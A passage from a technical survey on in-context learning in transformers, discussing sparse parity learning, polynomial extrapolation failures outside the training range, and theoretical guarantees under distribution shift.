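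Bhattamishra and colleagues discuss a known argument for why parities are hard to learn. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and a wrong guess gives almost no information about which parity is correct. If a method learns only from averages over the data, the number of queries it needs grows as a power of the number of bits n, with an exponent proportional to the number of hidden bits k. Gradient descent behaves much like such a method, so a transformer that imitates it inside its layers would need very many steps when k is large.

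This doesn't explain the failure with two hidden bits, since the feed-forward network trained by gradient descent solved that task. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) also points out that the hardness result applies to models that process each example separately. An algorithm that compares examples can find the hidden bits by Gaussian elimination, using a number of examples proportional to n. An in-context learner sees all the examples together, so the hardness result doesn't rule out that it could succeed.

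Simple rules can predict much better. A nearest-neighbour rule scored 81.7% on the two-bit task, and a transformer trained to imitate nearest neighbours did so perfectly. By a rough calculation, a weighted vote is correct about 96% of the time with 139 examples. It writes bits and labels as 1 and −1, gives each example's label the weight s² − 10, where s is the inner product of the example with the query, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding good transformer parameters through training. Bhattamishra and colleagues observed gradients close to zero after a few iterations, but left the reason open.

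Later work has found architectures that avoid the failure. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 24 layers for up to a million steps, but these models did no better than chance on the two-bit task. A two-layer Mamba solved it, and so did a transformer with a Mamba block in front.

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the transformer but added intermediate steps to each label. The first step gives the value of the first hidden bit, and each later step adds another hidden bit to the parity. For 15-bit inputs, training on about 122 functions gave more than 95% accuracy on held-out functions. With seven hidden bits, there are 6,435 functions in total. Without the steps, accuracy on held-out functions with two hidden bits was only slightly above chance, however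 many functions the model trained on.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) finds that transformers easily learn a single fixed sparse parity. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn one hidden parity from intermediate steps and later give the answer without them. In both cases, the weights store the hidden bits, so this isn't in-context learning. None of these works shows a standard transformer learning sparse parities in context from final labels alone.

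Abedsoltan and colleagues also tested functions from a different distribution than those used in training, with three hidden bits out of ten and intermediate steps. Accuracy on the removed functions was 96.2% when they removed every function containing both bit 4 and bit 6 from training, but 45.6% when they removed every function with bit 5 as its second hidden bit. Training in the first case still included each step the model needed, though not in that combination, whereas training in the second case never included adding bit 5 at the second step.

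### Polynomials outside the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, distinguish two definitions of in-context learning. Both require an error below a fixed tolerance once the prompt contains enough examples to determine the function:

- In-distribution in-context learning requires this when the function, the examples and the query all come from the training distributions.
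- Distribution-independent in-context learning requires it for every function in the class, every query, and any examples that determine the function.

Least squares meets the stricter definition for linear functions. To test whether transformers also meet it, Naim and colleagues trained a separate 12-layer model for each polynomial degree from 1 to 6. They drew the training coefficients and inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and added no noise to the labels. For the test functions, they drew the coefficients from a wider range, between −σ and σ, and kept the inputs between −1 and 1. The table shows the mean squared error.

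| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, degree 1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| Transformer, degree 6 | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 37.7 |
| Nadaraya–Watson, degree 1 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Kernel ridge regression, degree 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |

Least squares remains exact throughout. The transformer's error increases partly because the labels are larger, but its relative error grows too. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error for degree 1 rises from 0.00002 at σ = 1 to 0.02 at σ = 2, 0.15 at σ = 3 and 0.65 at σ = 10. Naim and colleagues call this a cliff, a word that fits the jump at the edge of the training range better than the more gradual rise beyond it.

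Multiplying the range of the coefficients by σ has the same effect as multiplying every label by σ, so the experiment tests whether predictions grow in proportion to the labels. Predictions from Nadaraya–Watson regression do, because they are linear in the labels, and their relative error stays between 0.05 and 0.07. The single softmax layer in most of the training theorems is also linear in the labels, so it can't fail in this way. In the models of Naim and colleagues, each label is a separate token and affects the attention scores as well as the values that attention averages.

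Changing the inputs also caused failures. A model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 became much less accurate between −1 and 0, although those inputs were no larger in magnitude. In a test on random neural networks with ten inputs, the relative error rose from 0.23 to 0.77 when the input range tripled.

Training on a wider range helped up to a point. With coefficients and inputs between −5 and 5, the error was 0.03 at σ = 5 and 1.61 at σ = 10. With a training range of −100 to 100, the error was about 2,200 even at σ = 1. That is tiny compared with the mean squared label in that training set, which is about 11 million. When most labels are huge, errors on functions with small labels add little to the squared loss, so training does little to reduce them.

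### Which components are responsible?

Naim and colleagues identify two possible causes in the architecture. One is the normalisation step just before the output, which rescales the final vector to a standard size. They prove that this step bounds the model's predictions for any prompt. A normalised vector with 256 entries has length at most 16 before a learned scale and shift are applied, and a continuous readout of a bounded vector is bounded. Every non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds any bound, so a model with this step can't meet the stricter definition on an unbounded domain. In the experiments, predictions flattened out at fixed values as the query moved away from the training range.

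This proof doesn't explain the errors at moderate σ. When Naim and colleagues trained a model without the final normalisation, its error was still 0.025 at σ = 2 and 36 at σ = 10.

The other suggested cause is that attention concentrates on too few tokens. This can be measured by 1/Σ_i attn_i², which equals the number of tokens when attention is uniform and 1 when a single token gets all of it. As the query moved outside the training range, the average of this measure in the first layer fell to about 1.8. A two-layer attention-only model also failed under larger coefficients, so the failure doesn't require feed-forward layers.

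The evidence that concentration causes the errors is weaker. Flattening the attention weights of a trained model didn't help, and neither did training with flatter weights from the start. Models that replaced softmax with linear attention or one of several other alternatives failed in qualitatively the same way. If concentration were the main cause, at least some of these changes should have prevented the failure.

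Another experiment suggests that label size matters a great deal. Naim and colleagues divided the labels in each prompt by their scale, then multiplied the prediction by the same scale. This improved accuracy far outside the training range but raised the error at σ = 1 to 0.10. They conclude that label size can't be the only explanation. But if the measured scale grows in proportion to the labels, the rescaled prompts have the same distribution for every σ. The relative error should then stay at about 0.23, which would eliminate the sharp rise in error outside the training range but make predictions much less accurate within it.

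### A guarantee under distribution shift

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. They let the test distribution of tasks, μ, differ from the training distribution, π, and measure the difference by the chi-squared divergence

χ²(μ, π) = E_π[(dμ/dπ)²] − 1.

The ratio dμ/dπ measures how much more common a task is at test time than in training. The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same and infinite if test tasks can fall in a region where training tasks never do.

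Their proof compares the transformer with the posterior mean g_π, the best possible prediction for someone who knows π and sees the prompt. If no function exceeds R in size, the expected test error is at most

4R √((χ²(μ, π) + 1) · 𝓔) + 2 E_μ[(g_π − f)²],

where 𝓔 is how much the transformer's average error on training tasks exceeds that of g_π. The first term comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how much a small average error can grow when some tasks become more common. The second term is the error of the ideal predictor. Ma and colleagues bound it for every function that training can produce, so a permitted shift doesn't change its rate.

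For example, suppose training coefficients are uniform between −10 and 10 and test coefficients are uniform between −1 and 1. Within the test range, each coefficient's test density is then 10 times its training density. For polynomials of degree 1, which have two coefficients, χ² + 1 is 100. For degree 6, with seven coefficients, it is 10 million, and 𝓔 has to be smaller by the same factor to keep the first term unchanged. If the training and test ranges are swapped, χ² is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

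Ma and colleagues also prove that one transformer can adapt to tasks of different difficulty. Training mixes functions of several smoothness levels without labeling which level each prompt comes from. For functions of smoothness s in d dimensions, the transformer's error still falls as N^(−2s/(2s+d)), the optimal rate for that level.

The error falls faster, as N^(−2s/(2s+r)), for multi-index functions, which depend on the input only through r directions. This holds even if r and s vary between tasks. With s = 2, r = 2 and N = 10,000 examples, the error is about 0.002, compared with 0.22 for general functions of 20 inputs, ignoring constants. If dμ/dπ is bounded, no method, even one that knows μ, can achieve a better rate.

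The theorem assumes that pretraining finds the empirical risk minimiser, which gradient descent may not find. It also requires a wide enough transformer and enough training prompts. Both must grow with the permitted shift, but the theorem doesn't give explicit sizes. In simulations with a 24-layer model and functions of a single direction, the errors were similar with and without a shift.

### How both findings can hold

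The theorem of Ma and colleagues covers only shifts within the training range, so it doesn't apply to Naim and colleagues' tests on functions outside that range. It also assumes that the input distribution stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested on inputs between −1 and 0.

The training range matters because even an ideal predictor can fail outside it. Suppose the training functions are a + bx with both coefficients between −1 and 1, and the labels have a tiny amount of noise. If a long test prompt comes from a line with a = 5, the posterior mean still assumes that a is at most 1, so it settles on the closest line that training allows. When the test coefficients are uniform between −σ and σ, its mean squared error works out as

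4(σ − 1)³/(9σ).

This is 0.22 at σ = 2, 1.19 at σ = 3, 5.69 at σ = 5 and 32.4 at σ = 10. The transformer's errors in the first row of the table are lower in every case. The comparison isn't exact because the actual training labels had no noise, but it shows that large errors outside the range can occur without a flaw in the architecture. A model could predict optimally on its training distribution and still fail the stricter definition, because the training loss doesn't measure accuracy on functions that never occur in training.

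A trained model can also succeed outside the training range. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* constructs a task that has zero density in training and proves that the trained model's error on it is negligible. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers trained on conjunctions still did well when the test conjunctions had twice as many terms on average. The outcome depends on which rule the model learns in training. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* proves that the loss of accuracy is at most proportional to a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one task distribution into the other. Unlike χ², this distance can stay finite outside the training range, but the bound grows with the shift.

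### What a promise about unseen functions covers

The most useful property to check in a training theorem is whether the model's predictions are linear in the labels. They are in the lookup proofs and in the models with shared nonlinear features, so those guarantees extend to functions with larger labels if the training tasks were varied enough for the model to learn the right weights. The tasks in the earlier example with three input vectors were not varied enough.

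In the softmax model of Nishikawa and colleagues, the labels also affect the attention weights, so a guarantee for labels of one size doesn't automatically extend to labels of another size. If the attention weights didn't depend on the labels, the model couldn't find a hidden direction from few examples.

Few of the training theorems guarantee accuracy on new inputs, and none of those that do covers general smooth functions. A theorem about a single layer also can't show that a deep transformer will handle larger labels, because the single layer has no final normalisation and usually computes attention scores without the labels.
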